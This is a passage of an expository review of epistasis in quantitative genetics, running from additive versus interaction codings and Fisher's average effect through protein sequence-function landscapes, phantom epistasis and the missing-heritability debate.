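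Huang and Mackay then simulated 5,000 individuals with 1,000 loci, using additive, dominant or pairwise epistatic gene action, and analysed each population with each coding. Every coding almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance, whatever the true gene action.

They also tested the codings on the heights of 5,497 unrelated people of European ancestry. In one analysis they treated the rarer allele at every site as recessive, and in another they paired sites at random and coded only the product of each pair. By the central estimates, both explained more of the variance in height than the additive coding did. Random pairing can do this even though nobody believes height depends on randomly chosen pairs, because when nearly everyone carries the same two alleles at one site, the product of two sites mostly tracks the other site. A model made only of interactions can therefore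 imitate a model made of single loci.

Huang and Mackay reject the inference that epistasis is unimportant because additive variance is large. The same reasoning, applied to these results, would imply that additive gene action is unimportant, which they also reject. They say that their own codings have no practical use, and they would keep the standard coding for predicting the response to selection and the resemblance between relatives.

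The standard coding matches the way parents pass on alleles. It also did best in the simulations when the coding did not match the gene action, probably because it doesn't require knowing which allele is dominant or which loci interact. These are good reasons, beyond habit, for breeders to use it, but they are not evidence of how the genes work.

### A simulated herd with known interactions

Nobody knows the true gene action in real animals, so Wientjes and colleagues, in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, simulated a livestock population and chose the gene action themselves. They gave it 2,000 loci affecting one trait and made 90% of them interact. They copied the pattern of interactions from yeast, where most loci have a few partners and a few have many. For each interacting pair, they drew a separate random deviation for each of the nine possible genotypes.

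In this herd, functional epistasis generated almost half of the variation in total genetic value, and functional additive effects generated 19%. Yet the genetic variance was 62% additive, 33% dominance and only 5% epistatic. Estimates for litter size in pigs are reasonably close to these variance proportions, so the mostly additive variance in litter size is compatible with genes that interact heavily.

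The team also used the simulated herd to test how long average effects last, comparing those before selection with those 50 generations later at loci that still varied. Without selection, the correlation was 0.95. It fell to 0.65 when parents were selected on their own trait values, and to about 0.46 under genomic selection. In a version of the herd with dominance but no epistasis, it stayed around 0.94 even with selection. Context therefore matters a good deal over 50 generations of selection. After the first ten generations of genomic selection, though, the correlation was still about 0.90, a decline that a breeder could handle by re-estimating marker effects regularly.

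The simulation can't show how much epistasis real livestock have, because Wientjes and colleagues set the strength of the interactions themselves. They copied the network of interacting genes from yeast but drew the interaction sizes at random.

### Evidence that works in one direction

The argument so far removes a piece of evidence against interaction but supplies none in favour. Variance components can supply some. Huang and Mackay point out that purely additive gene action contributes only to additive variance, whereas epistasis contributes to several components. Finding hardly any epistatic variance therefore leaves open whether the genes interact, but finding epistatic variance well beyond a study's margin of error shows that they do, at least on the scale on which the researchers measured the trait.

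In yeast, the share of variance that additive effects explain differs widely between traits. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (2026), genetic differences explained 95% to 99% of the variance in each of ten traits. Additive effects explained 76% for yeast exposed to cadmium chloride but only 38% for yeast in an ordinary rich medium. Bloom and colleagues (2015) studied more than 4,000 offspring of a yeast cross and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation in yeast*. Because that finding is about variation, it is compatible with a lot of functional epistasis, but it is also compatible with most of the genes behind those traits barely interacting.

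Huang and Mackay's remedy is to find the loci behind a trait and test them directly, for example by editing particular genes in a known genetic background.

### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

The philosopher William Wimsatt approached the problem from the other end, by asking what it would take for a whole to be nothing more than its parts. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, sets four conditions for calling a property of a system a mere aggregate:

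- Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
- Adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its kind.
- Taking the system apart and regrouping the parts leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

Mass passes all four tests, but volume doesn't, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, fails the last test because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would alone.

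Epistasis violates the last condition by definition. But Wimsatt argues that even without epistasis, a genome would not be a mere sum of its genes. Moving a gene to another position can change what it does, which violates the first condition. Adding or removing large stretches of a genome usually kills the organism, which violates the second. These violations rarely show up in studies of variation within a population, because nearly all of its members have the same genes in the same order.

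Wimsatt warns more broadly that additivity often depends on conditions that researchers have held fixed and then forgotten. In a row of ideal amplifiers, each feeding the next, the total amplification is the product of the separate ones, whatever their order. Wimsatt counts this as an aggregate too, although the amplifications multiply rather than add. If an engineer rewires the same amplifiers partly in parallel, the order starts to matter. Genes for eye colour may likewise add across a population of flies, but only because all the flies have eyes, which depend on many other genes. On this view the additivity is real but holds only under those fixed conditions.

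Every gene has an effect only in a context, so geneticists can't use that fact to identify which genes' effects they can safely generalize from one population to another. Woodward's (2009) concept of stability, from *Causation in Biology*, is more useful. A causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. Stability comes in degrees, because a relationship can hold across many backgrounds or only a few.

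Whether a claim about a gene's effect holds across contexts also depends on how specific the claim is. In the plants, the first variant adds 4 cm on its own and 7 cm alongside the second, so it makes plants taller in both backgrounds but adds 4 cm in only one. In Cordell's mice, B darkens the hair of every mouse without G and of no mouse with it. Some of the average effects that Monnahan and Kelly calculated for monkeyflowers changed sign with allele frequencies, so even a claim about the direction of those effects would not hold at all frequencies.

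Put this way, the claim that a gene has an effect only in a context is true but not very informative, because it leaves out what matters, which is how much a particular allele's effect changes across the backgrounds and environments that someone cares about. We can learn that only by measuring the effect in those conditions.

### An average can still be a cause

Supporters of additive models have a good reply to the charge that an average effect is merely descriptive. In a clinical trial, researchers give a drug to a random half of the patients and compare the two groups. The drug may help some patients and harm others, but it still caused the average difference. Lee and Chow (2013), in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, argue that Fisher meant average effects in the same way. He described the average effect as the change that would follow from replacing one allele with the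 other, as mutation might, without changing the environment or the mating system.

Falconer (1985) found in *A note on Fisher's 'average effect' and 'average excess'* that a common definition of the average effect breaks down when mating isn't random. Lee and Chow trace the problem to how one averages the effects of replacing one allele with another, and show this with a single locus. Suppose that in a population of 100, 40 individuals have no copies of an allele, 40 have one and 20 have two. Going from no copies to one raises the trait by 3 units, and going from one copy to two lowers it by 2.

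If an experimenter picks genes at random and converts those of the other type, two-thirds of the conversions give the first copy (a change of +3) and one-third give the second (a change of −2). The average change is (2 × 3 − 1 × 2)/3 = 4/3, but the slope of Fisher's fitted line is 6/7. The two differ because random conversions change how alleles pair up in the population, and Fisher required that pattern to stay the same. To preserve it, the experimenter must make the two kinds of replacement in the ratio 4 to 3. The average change is then (4 × 3 − 3 × 2)/7 = 6/7, so the fitted slope is the average result of real interventions made in this ratio.

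This works when genotypes and environments are independent. If, for instance, carriers of one allele tend to live in better conditions, the fitted slope can differ from the experimental result. Lee and Chow would then keep the experimental definition rather than the slope.

Their reply is correct, but it does not refute Lewontin's argument. Although the average change of 6/7 of a unit is the right number for forecasting how the whole population will change, no individual in the example changes by that amount. Each replacement either adds 3 units or subtracts 2, and someone deciding whether to edit one embryo would need to know which.

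The two sides can agree that an allele caused something and still draw different lessons from it. Lewontin imagines a chain in which an allele affects skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the person earns little. Lee and Chow count every step in such a chain as part of the allele's effect, as when a gene for digesting milk makes people taller by leading them to drink more of it. By their definition, the allele in Lewontin's example lowers income, on average, in that society. It would stop doing so if employers stopped discriminating, even though the gene and its chemistry would be unchanged.

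## The case that most interaction comes from the scale or reference chosen

Biochemists can now build thousands of versions of one protein, each with a different combination of mutations, and they often find widespread interactions among the mutations. Some suspect that the proteins are simpler than these results suggest. Calculating an interaction term requires choosing a scale for the trait and a reference from which to measure effects, and a different choice can shrink or remove the term.

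If each allele makes a plant 1% taller, the alleles' effects multiply when height is measured in centimetres, so an additive model needs an interaction term. On a logarithmic scale, the effects on the same plants add, and the interaction term is zero.

### An additive quantity behind a curve

Disease risk needs a different scale, because it can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Statisticians often convert it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of getting the disease divided by the chance of not getting it. A risk of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, and a risk of 20% to −1.4. Suppose a variant adds 2 to anyone's log-odds. A person with a 1% risk goes from −4.6 to −2.6, a risk of about 7%, and a person with a 20% risk goes from −1.4 to 0.6, a risk of about 65%. The variant adds about 6 percentage points to the first person's risk and about 45 to the second's.

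If these two people differ only in a second variant, the interaction term is 65 − 7 − 20 + 1 = 39 percentage points, but it is zero in log-odds. The first variant's effect on risk depends only on the person's starting risk. It would raise a risk of 80% to about 97%, a gain of 17 points.

Geneticists speak of global epistasis when an additive hidden quantity passes through one curved function to give the measured trait. Specific epistasis is interaction between particular loci that no single such curve removes. Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits*, point out that global epistasis takes far fewer numbers to describe. With 100 loci, it takes about 100 effects and a few more numbers for the curve. Specific interactions between pairs could require another 4,950 numbers, one for each pair.

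The distinction is meaningful only if the curve is simple. If three loci have the values 1, 2 and 4, the eight possible genotypes have eight different totals, from 0 to 7. A curve that could both rise and fall could then give each genotype any trait value, so every pattern would count as global epistasis. A curve that only rises is much more restrictive, because an allele that raises the hidden quantity can never lower the trait. Such a curve could produce the haploid sweet peas if a plant needs two variants to cross a threshold, but it could not produce Cordell's mice, because the grey allele darkens a white mouse and lightens a black one.

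### Rare variants and polygenic risk

Some people carry a single rare variant that greatly raises their risk of a disease. Everyone also carries many common variants with small effects, which geneticists add up into a polygenic score. Fahed, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Polygenic background modifies penetrance of monogenic variants for tier 1 genomic conditions*, examined how the two combine in 80,928 people. They studied rare variants that raise the risk of three diseases: coronary artery disease (through very high cholesterol), breast cancer (through *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* variants) and colorectal cancer (through Lynch syndrome).

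Among carriers, the estimated risk by age 75 varied enormously between the lowest and highest percentiles of the polygenic score. It ranged from 17% to 78% for coronary artery disease, from 13% to 76% for breast cancer and from 11% to 80% for colorectal cancer. For colorectal cancer, the full comparison is:

| | Lowest percentile of polygenic score | Highest percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No Lynch variant | 0.7% | 8.7% |
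| Lynch variant | 11.3% | 79.7% |

A Lynch variant adds about 11 percentage points at the low end of the score and 71 at the high end, so the interaction term is about 60 points. Fahed and colleagues calculated these four risks with a model rather than observing them directly. Their cohort contained only 76 carriers, fewer than one per percentile. The model adds the effects of the rare variant and the score on the logarithm of the hazard, the rate at which people who are still healthy develop the disease. It has no interaction term, so all 60 points come from converting the sum into a probability.

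If effects are additive in log-odds, the polygenic score should have the same effect on log-odds in carriers and noncarriers. For breast cancer, each standard deviation of the score multiplied the odds by 1.44 in carriers and 1.57 in noncarriers. For coronary artery disease, the figures were 2.31 and 1.74. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 56 carriers, the heart disease comparison had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the carriers' figure was below 0.71 or above 5.79. The breast cancer comparison had 845 carriers, which gave it the same chance of detecting a figure below 1.25 or above 2.01. Additivity in log-odds is therefore a reasonable approximation for breast cancer, but it remains an open question for heart disease.

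Fahed and colleagues also removed the part of the heart disease score that predicts LDL cholesterol, and their results barely changed. Most of the polygenic risk therefore seems to act through pathways other than the one the rare variants disrupt. Genes with biologically separate effects can still show a large interaction when a doctor expresses the result as a risk.

Heyne, Ludwig and Schmidt (2026), in *Polygenic scores as modifiers in Mendelian diseases*, review similar findings across many conditions and interpret them with the liability-threshold model. In this model, genetic and environmental effects add up to a hidden liability, and a person becomes ill when it passes a threshold. The model also helps explain why a variant can look more dangerous in a clinic than in the general population. Carriers who reach a clinic probably have more of the other risk factors. According to *Common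 genetic variants modify disease risk and clinical presentation in monogenic diabetes*, harmful variants in the gene *HNF1A* led to diabetes by age 40 in over 90% of carriers in clinical cohorts, but in under 30% of carriers in population cohorts.

Some interactions may remain after a change of scale. In a Finnish study that Heyne and colleagues cite, the lifetime risk of breast cancer for carriers of a *CHEK2* variant was 9% in the lowest tenth of polygenic scores and 59% in the highest. For carriers of a more dangerous *PALB2* variant, it was 49% and 84%. The difference between the lowest and highest tenths was therefore 50 percentage points for *CHEK2* carriers and 35 for *PALB2* carriers. In log-odds, the differences are still unequal, at 2.7 and 1.7. Estimates for the extreme tenths of carriers of one variant are uncertain, so this is only a hint of specific epistasis. In another study,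 a polygenic score for stroke made no detectable difference to people with CADASIL, an inherited disease of the small blood vessels. That may be because the study was too small, or because strokes in CADASIL have different causes from the strokes the score predicts.

The interaction still matters when geneticists choose a better scale. A woman with a *BRCA1* variant who is considering preventive surgery needs to know her risk as a percentage, which depends heavily on the rest of her genome. With log-odds, a geneticist can describe the variant's effect with one number for everybody and convert to a risk at the end.

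### The same landscape from two references

The second choice is where to measure from. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, illustrate it with the pattern of the haploid sweet peas, where the trait needs both variants. Measured from the wild type, which has neither, the landscape is

y = x₁x₂,

with presence coded as 1 and absence as 0, as before. There are no single effects, only one interaction of 1.

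Now code the presence of a variant as +1 and its absence as −1, and call the new variables z₁ and z₂. The same landscape becomes

y = ¼ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂ + ¼z₁z₂.

The effects are now deviations from the average of all four genotypes, and each of the four coefficients is ¼. Researchers call this a Walsh–Hadamard expansion and also use it for neural networks. A plant with both variants scores ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, and a plant with only the first scores ¼ + ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. The last three terms contribute equally to the variance, and two of them are single effects, so single effects account for two-thirds of it, the same 67% that the sweet peas had when each variant had a frequency of one half.

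With two loci, changing the reference genotype changes the single effects but can't remove the interaction, which is 1 or −1 from any of the four genotypes. With more loci, the choice of reference also affects how complicated the interactions look. Suppose the trait needs three variants. With the wild type as the reference, no single variant or pair has an effect, and the only nonzero term is a three-way interaction of 1. With the average of all eight genotypes as the reference, the average, the three single effects, the three pairwise interactions and the three-way interaction all have coefficients of ⅛. All of these terms except the average contribute equally to the variance, so single effects and pairwise interactions together explain six-sevenths of it, or 86%.

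No experiment could show that one of these references is correct. An organism that starts as the wild type and acquires one mutation at a time gains nothing until the third mutation, so the wild type is the natural reference for studying its evolution. In a population where the variants recombine freely and each has a frequency of one half, the average is the better reference.

### Twenty protein datasets

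In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024), Park, Metzger and Thornton applied both ideas to real proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and experimenters can replace the amino acid at any site with one of the 19 others. Park and colleagues reanalysed 20 datasets from antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and other molecules. In each, the experimenters had varied 3 to 16 sites, giving 32 to 160,000 possible genotypes.

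Their reference-free method starts from the average trait value of all the genotypes. The effect of an amino acid at a site is the average for genotypes that have it, minus the overall average. The effect of a pair is the average for genotypes that have both amino acids, minus what the overall average and the two single effects predict. This is Fisher's scheme with every genotype given equal weight. The effects that apply to a genotype add up to a hidden score s, and an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, converts the score into the measured trait y:

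y = L + (U − L)/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

L and U are the lowest and highest values the trait can take. They might be biological limits or the limits of the measuring equipment.

Park and colleagues fitted each model to some of the genotypes and tested it on the rest. The table gives the median share of variance that the models explained in the test genotypes.

| Terms in the model | Without the curve | With the curve |
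|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 59% | 92% |
| Single effects and pairs | 87% | 96% |
| Single effects, pairs and triples | 95% | 98% |

Models that included pairwise interactions and the curve explained at least 92% of the variance in every dataset. In any dataset, at most 2% of the genotypes differed from the prediction by more than a fifth of the trait's range. But when Park and colleagues calculated effects directly from each wild type and used them to predict genotypes with more mutations, the models explained a median of less than 20% of the variance.

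The curve helped most where many genotypes were at a limit. The most extreme case was an antibody called CR9114 binding to an influenza B protein, where 99.9% of the antibody's 65,536 possible versions were at the lower limit. Single effects explained 1% of the variance without the curve and 97% with it. A mutation that weakens binding makes no visible difference to an antibody that already fails to bind, and a model without the curve has to represent this as thousands of separate interactions.

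These results are good evidence that much of the apparent complexity in such experiments comes from limits on the trait, but weaker evidence that amino acids act independently. Specific pairwise interactions explained 38% of the variance in a green fluorescent protein, even when the model included the curve. The experimenters had also left most of each protein unchanged. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have preserved its overall shape, and that interactions among many sites might appear in a larger library that included proteins with different folds.

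### The dispute over the method

Desai's laboratory had produced several of the 20 datasets and reported important high-order interactions (those among three or more sites). Dupic and colleagues responded in January 2024 to an early version of the reanalysis. Park and colleagues answered in late 2024 with *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*.

Dupic and colleagues first objected that the reference-free method was not new. Converting 0 and 1 into −1 and +1 only changes the units, so a least-squares fit makes the same predictions with either coding. The poor results with the wild type as the reference came from calculating each effect from a few noisy measurements, which most of the original studies hadn't done.

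Park and colleagues accept that the predictions are identical but say that the coefficients can mislead. In the sweet peas, a least-squares fit of single effects alone gives each variant its average effect, 0.5. A researcher who took 0.5 for the variant's effect in the wild type would be wrong, because that effect is zero. Dupic and colleagues also say that coefficients measured from the wild type keep their meaning only if the model includes most of the relevant interactions, so the two sides are closer on this point than a reader would expect from their titles.

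They disagree more sharply about whether high-order interactions can matter while explaining little variance. Park and colleagues call the idea self-contradictory. But in the trait that needs three variants, the three-way interaction measured from the wild type is as large as the trait itself, yet it accounts for only 14% of the variance around the average. Both numbers are correct, and the large interaction from the wild type could cause an evolving protein to get stuck. Park and colleagues are right, though, that measurement error can make interactions appear large when none exist. In one of their simulations, the true five-way interactions were all zero, but a little noise made them look larger than any other effects.

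For CR9114 binding to an H1 influenza protein, Dupic and colleagues report some five-way interactions as large as 0.5, with an estimated error of about 0.005. Random noise is unlikely to explain these interactions, but a limit on the measurements could still produce them, so the curve matters more to the dispute than noise does.

Dupic and colleagues argue that the curve is unjustified when the trait is already a free energy. The free energy of binding measures how tightly two molecules hold together, and mutations that affect separate contacts should contribute to it separately. If the effects already add on this scale, adding a curve could hide real interactions. They simulated a protein with four specific interactions and no curve, then fitted a model with only single-mutation effects. The simulated trait still looked curved when plotted against the model's predictions.

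Park and colleagues reply that these experiments don't measure free energy directly. Researchers usually infer it from a signal such as fluorescence, which can be detected only within a certain range. In seven of the nine free-energy datasets, many variants fell outside that range, and the curve simplified the description of all seven. When Park and colleagues repeated the simulation with a model that included pairwise effects, the curve made almost no difference to the results. When the model included only single effects, the curve slightly overstated how much they explained.

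The two groups interpret the H1 data differently. More than 30% of the variants cluster near 9.5 on the scale of binding strength, and none reaches 10. To Park and colleagues, that looks like the top of the measurable range. Including the curve raises the variance explained by single effects and pairs from 87% to 95%. Dupic and colleagues point out that the same technique gave values above 10 for another antibody and target, and that within each of several clusters at high or low binding strength, the variants shared particular mutations. Park and colleagues answer that the upper limit may differ between antibodies. That is plausible, but the better fit can't confirm it, because specific interactions might also produce a cluster.

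Free energies don't always add, either. *A thermodynamic cycle to predict the competitive inhibition outcomes* (2025) calculated how two mutations change an enzyme's binding to its normal target and to a drug. In both cases, the combined effect of the mutations was very different from the sum of their separate effects. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (2025) fits both kinds of model to its data because there is no way to know in advance which is better.

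### Curves with independent support

A curve is more convincing when there is a physical reason for it. A protein usually has to fold to work, and the share of its molecules that are folded rises with its stability along an S-shaped curve. Suppose the folded state is favoured by 4.5 kilocalories per mole, and two mutations each reduce this by 2. Because the original protein has stability to spare, either mutation alone lowers the folded share at body temperature only from 99.9% to about 98%, but both together lower it to about 69%.

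Birgy, Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1*, tested this explanation in an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. They made more than 14,000 double mutants within a stretch of 11 amino acids and measured how well bacteria carrying each one grew in amoxicillin. About 90% of the mutations that were not always lethal had effects that depended on how harmful the other mutation was.

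Birgy and colleagues assumed that the effects of mutations on protein stability add up, and that growth is proportional to the share of protein that is folded. The interactions this model produced correlated with the measured ones at 0.81. When they fitted the model to single mutants alone, it still predicted the interactions in double mutants with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to a whole dataset, because no double mutants were used in the fitting. When they instead measured resistance by the amount of antibiotic needed to stop growth, the correlation in the same test fell to between 0.16 and 0.47, probably because those measurements were noisier.

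The model's errors were larger for amino acids close together in the folded protein, and four of the five worst-predicted pairs of sites were less than 6 ångströms apart. One mutation, for example, seemed to compensate for a change in electric charge at the neighbouring site. One would expect specific interactions like these to remain after accounting for stability.

In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, Metzger, Park and colleagues analysed 160,000 versions of a protein that switches genes on by attaching to DNA. For a subset of the versions that worked, their hidden score explained 75% of the variance in binding energies that researchers had measured by another method. Single effects accounted for more than half of the variance in the score, and three-way interactions for only 2%. Yet pairwise interactions mostly determined which of two DNA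 sequences the protein preferred. An additive model would therefore miss much of what makes this protein switch from one target to the other, even with a well-supported curve.

Including every pairwise interaction also requires a large number of terms. *How far can you go?*, a 2026 review, accepts pairwise interactions as a suitable approximation, but estimates that a protein of 300 amino acids has about 18 million combinations of two amino acids at two sites. Park and colleagues found that a few dozen terms or fewer could explain 90% of the variance in all but one of their datasets. For CR9114 and influenza B, ten single effects were enough, but identifying them still took measurements of about 16,000 variants.

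Global epistasis can also shape evolution without any specific interactions. Schulte and colleagues simulated proteins that evolve from one function to another, such as from blue to red fluorescence. An additive trait determined the function, and proteins with trait values near zero had neither function. When the mutations had a suitable mix of large and small effects, the proteins could often switch function only through one or a few intermediate versions. Biologists had attributed a similar bottleneck in a real fluorescent protein to specific interactions.

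Better experiments could settle much of the argument about the curve. Predicting randomly chosen genotypes from the same library is a fairly easy test, because the model was fitted to many of their close relatives. A harder test is to fit the model to variants with one or two mutations and predict those with many. For CR9114, researchers could also use a method that can detect stronger binding to remeasure the variants that cluster near 9.5. If Park and colleagues are right that the original method hid the differences, the variants should spread out in roughly the order of their hidden scores. If they stay together, the limit lies in the antibody itself, and researchers would have to find out which mutations cause it.

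## How much interaction human populations show

Human geneticists can study only the combinations of mutations that people happen to carry, whereas biochemists can build every combination of a few mutations. Recent studies of hundreds of thousands of people have found dozens of credible interactions, mostly affecting substances and cells in the blood. The largest explain only about 1% of a trait's variance. All interactions together might explain much more, but nobody has measured the total precisely.

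### Too many pairs, too little signal

A genome-wide association study tests variants one at a time for a link with a trait. Geneticists usually accept a link if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than five times in 100 million (P < 5 × 10⁻⁸). Interactions between pairs of variants are much harder to detect because there are so many pairs to test. A set of 500,000 variants contains about 125 billion pairs, so keeping the risk of any false positive at 5% requires P < 4 × 10⁻¹³.

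Listopad, Renjith and Peng (2026), in *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes*, tested several programs that search for interacting pairs of variants. On real data from 11,666 children, only one program could search the whole genome within a day, so they searched only chromosome 11. Even there, a pair among the 24,699 variants needed P below 1.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ to count as significant. On simulated data in which they had planted strong interactions, the best program found 55% of them. Most programs also reported many false pairs, and they usually scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards real finds and penalises false ones.

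Interactions between small effects are also likely to be tiny. In Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues' *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (2026), the average common variant with a detectable effect explained 0.023% of a trait's variance. A study needs about 130,000 people for an even chance of detecting such a variant. If two of these variants interact, and the interaction is as large as the product of their effects, it explains 0.023% of 0.023% of the variance, or about five millionths of one percent. A search through all 125 billion pairs would need roughly a billion people for the same chance of finding it. An unsuccessful search can therefore rule out large interactions between common variants, but not small ones.

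### Phantom epistasis

Even a pair of variants that passes the threshold may not interact. Many studies measure only some sites, and an unmeasured variant nearby can make the pair appear to interact, which geneticists call phantom epistasis.

Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025), in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, give an example with eight haploid genomes. Two carry neither of two measured variants, two carry only the first, two carry only the second, and two carry both. The two with both also carry an unmeasured third variant. If only this third variant affects the trait, and it adds 2 units, the averages of the four groups are 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the interaction term is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The data have the same pattern as the haploid sweet peas, even though the measured variants have no effect and the third acts additively.

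Something like this seems to have happened to a well-known 2014 study in *Nature*. Gibran Hemani and colleagues measured the activity of 7,339 genes in the blood of 846 people and reported that 501 pairs of common variants interacted to influence gene activity. Thirty of the pairs, affecting 19 genes, also passed a strict test in two other groups of people.

Later that year, Wood and colleagues repeated the tests in 450 people whose whole genomes had been sequenced and found many of the interactions again. They then added to each model the single variant most strongly associated with the gene's activity, which the original study had often not measured. According to Ignatieva and Ferreira, none of the interactions remained significant after this change. Hemani's team later said, more cautiously, that the result explained "a large fraction" of the interactions.

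Hemani's team first replied that unmeasured variants couldn't explain interactions between distant loci, because such loci are not inherited together. They changed their minds after further work, published as *Phantom epistasis between unlinked loci* (2021). If a measured variant is an imperfect stand-in for an unmeasured one that strongly affects a nearby gene, their test could produce too many false positives even when the second locus is far away.

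Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues retracted their 2014 *Nature* paper in August 2021. The senior author told Retraction Watch that the original interpretation was "no longer fully valid" (*Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics*, 2021). In *Retraction Note* (2021), they wrote that all 14 authors accepted the new interpretation, but one, Greg Gibson, disagreed with retracting the paper. They were concerned that the interactions came from inflated statistics, but did not claim that every one was false.

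Ignatieva and Ferreira explain which unmeasured variants can cause the problem. The copies of a stretch of DNA in a population have a family tree, and a mutation on one branch passes to all the copies that descend from it, a group called a clade. If the copies with both measured variants form a clade, a mutation on its branch could mark exactly those copies, as the third variant does in the example. The same problem can arise if the copies with only the first variant, only the second or neither form a clade. An additive model that includes the two measured variants and a variant marking any one of these four groups can reproduce the interaction exactly.

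Their program, Spectre, looks for such clades in family trees reconstructed from sequenced genomes. It then calculates how large an effect an unmeasured variant would need to produce the reported interaction. For 12 of the retracted pairs, effects of 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations could be enough, according to one of its tests. The interactions could still be real, because a real interaction can produce the same data as an unmeasured variant. In simulations, though, the program could usually distinguish the two when the loci were 500,000 DNA letters apart, so geneticists may not have to discard every interaction between neighbouring variants.

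Some interactions have survived this kind of check. In *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping*, Brown, Buil and colleagues (2014) replicated 131 interactions, and 57 of them stayed significant after the team accounted for the effects of single sequenced variants.

### When families overstate heritability

Geneticists can look for interactions by comparing relatives, without finding the loci involved. For years, the variants they had identified explained much less of the variation in most traits than family studies attributed to genes. They called the difference missing heritability, and many expected to find it in undiscovered variants. In 2012, Zuk and colleagues proposed that some of it might not exist, because interactions can make family-based estimates too high.

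Their main example was a limiting-pathway trait, which depends on several inputs and takes the value of the scarcest one. Consider two independent inputs that both follow a normal distribution. Each has an additive heritability of 80%, and relatives share no environment. If a pair of relatives has a correlation of ρ for each input, their correlation for the trait is

r(ρ) = [ρ + (2/π)(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ arcsin ρ − 1)] / (2 − 2/π).

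The trait correlation is 0.746 for identical twins, whose ρ is 0.8, and 0.331 for fraternal twins, whose ρ is 0.4. Twin researchers commonly estimate heritability as twice the difference between the two correlations, which gives 2 × (0.746 − 0.331) = 0.83. But the additive variance is only 0.8/(2 − 2/π), or 59%, of the total. Even if every variant were known, their additive effects would fall 24 percentage points short of the twin estimate. Zuk and colleagues called this excess phantom heritability. They calculated that it could account for 80% of the missing heritability of Crohn's disease if three pathways limited the disease in this way.

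Studies of whole genomes have since filled much of the gap. Wainschtein and colleagues analysed 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers. They estimated how much some 40 million variants contribute additively to 34 traits by checking whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA are also slightly more alike in those traits. Unrelated people share very few combinations of variants beyond what chance predicts, so interactions affect this estimate almost entirely through the variants' average effects. On average, the variants explained 28.4% of a trait's variance (standard error 0.2 percentage points).

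Wainschtein and colleagues then estimated narrow-sense heritability, the additive share of trait variance, from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same biobank. On average, the sequenced variants explained 88% of this heritability, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. The ratio of the variant-based estimate to the estimate from relatives ranged from 0.34 for telomere length (standard error 0.04) to 1.29 for alanine aminotransferase, a liver enzyme (standard error 0.26), though the latter is statistically consistent with 1. For height, which was measured more precisely, variants explained 70.9% of the variance and the estimate from relatives was 88.2%, a ratio of 0.80.

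This leaves less for Zuk and colleagues' explanation to account for, because rare variants explain heritability that might otherwise have been attributed to interactions. The remaining 12% could also come from extremely rare variants, poorly sequenced parts of the genome or environments that relatives share.

However, the 88% is an imperfect test of the inflation because, for most traits, Wainschtein and colleagues had already tried to remove interactions from the family estimate by adding a term for the square of relatedness. In the two-input trait, that term would absorb nearly all the inflation. The family estimate would then be about 59%, the same as the estimate from unrelated people, and the ratio would be close to 1 even though the twin estimate was 83%.

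The ratio also does not measure functional epistasis. In the two-input trait, raising one input has no effect in a person who is short of the other, yet 79% of the genetic variance is additive.

A more direct check compares methods that interactions affect differently. Full siblings share half their DNA on average, but some pairs share slightly more or less. Sibling regression tests whether the pairs that share more DNA are also more alike. Because siblings also share some combinations, its estimate for the two-input trait would be about 74%. Relatedness disequilibrium regression also uses the chance differences in what children inherit, but it relies mostly on pairs from different families, and its estimate would be about 59%.

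According to the essay *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, sibling regression and a method that largely excludes interactions both gave an average heritability of about 30%, in separate studies of 14 traits each. This agreement is evidence against large pairwise interactions, though the traits mostly differed between the two studies. Body mass index may be an exception, with estimates of 39% to 55% from sibling regression and 29% to 34% from methods that largely exclude interactions. Twin studies usually estimate 50% to 60% for an average trait, and the essay attributes the excess to shared environments. Interactions among many loci at once might also contribute, because identical twins share all such combinations while other siblings share few of them.

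Hivert and colleagues estimated interaction variance directly in 2021, using data on 70 traits from about 255,000 unrelated people. Additive effects of common variants explained an average of 20.8% of trait variance. The estimate for pairwise interactions was 5.5%, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If it were correct, these interactions would explain about a quarter as much variance as the additive effects.

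### Testing one variant against the whole background

Geneticists can avoid searching through billions of pairs by testing whether a variant's effect depends on the rest of the genome taken together. Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, did this with a polygenic score. For each variant, they fitted

trait = α + β × variant + γ × score + δ × variant × score.

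A non-zero δ means the variant's effect differs between people with high and low scores. Checking for this requires one test per variant, as in an ordinary association study.

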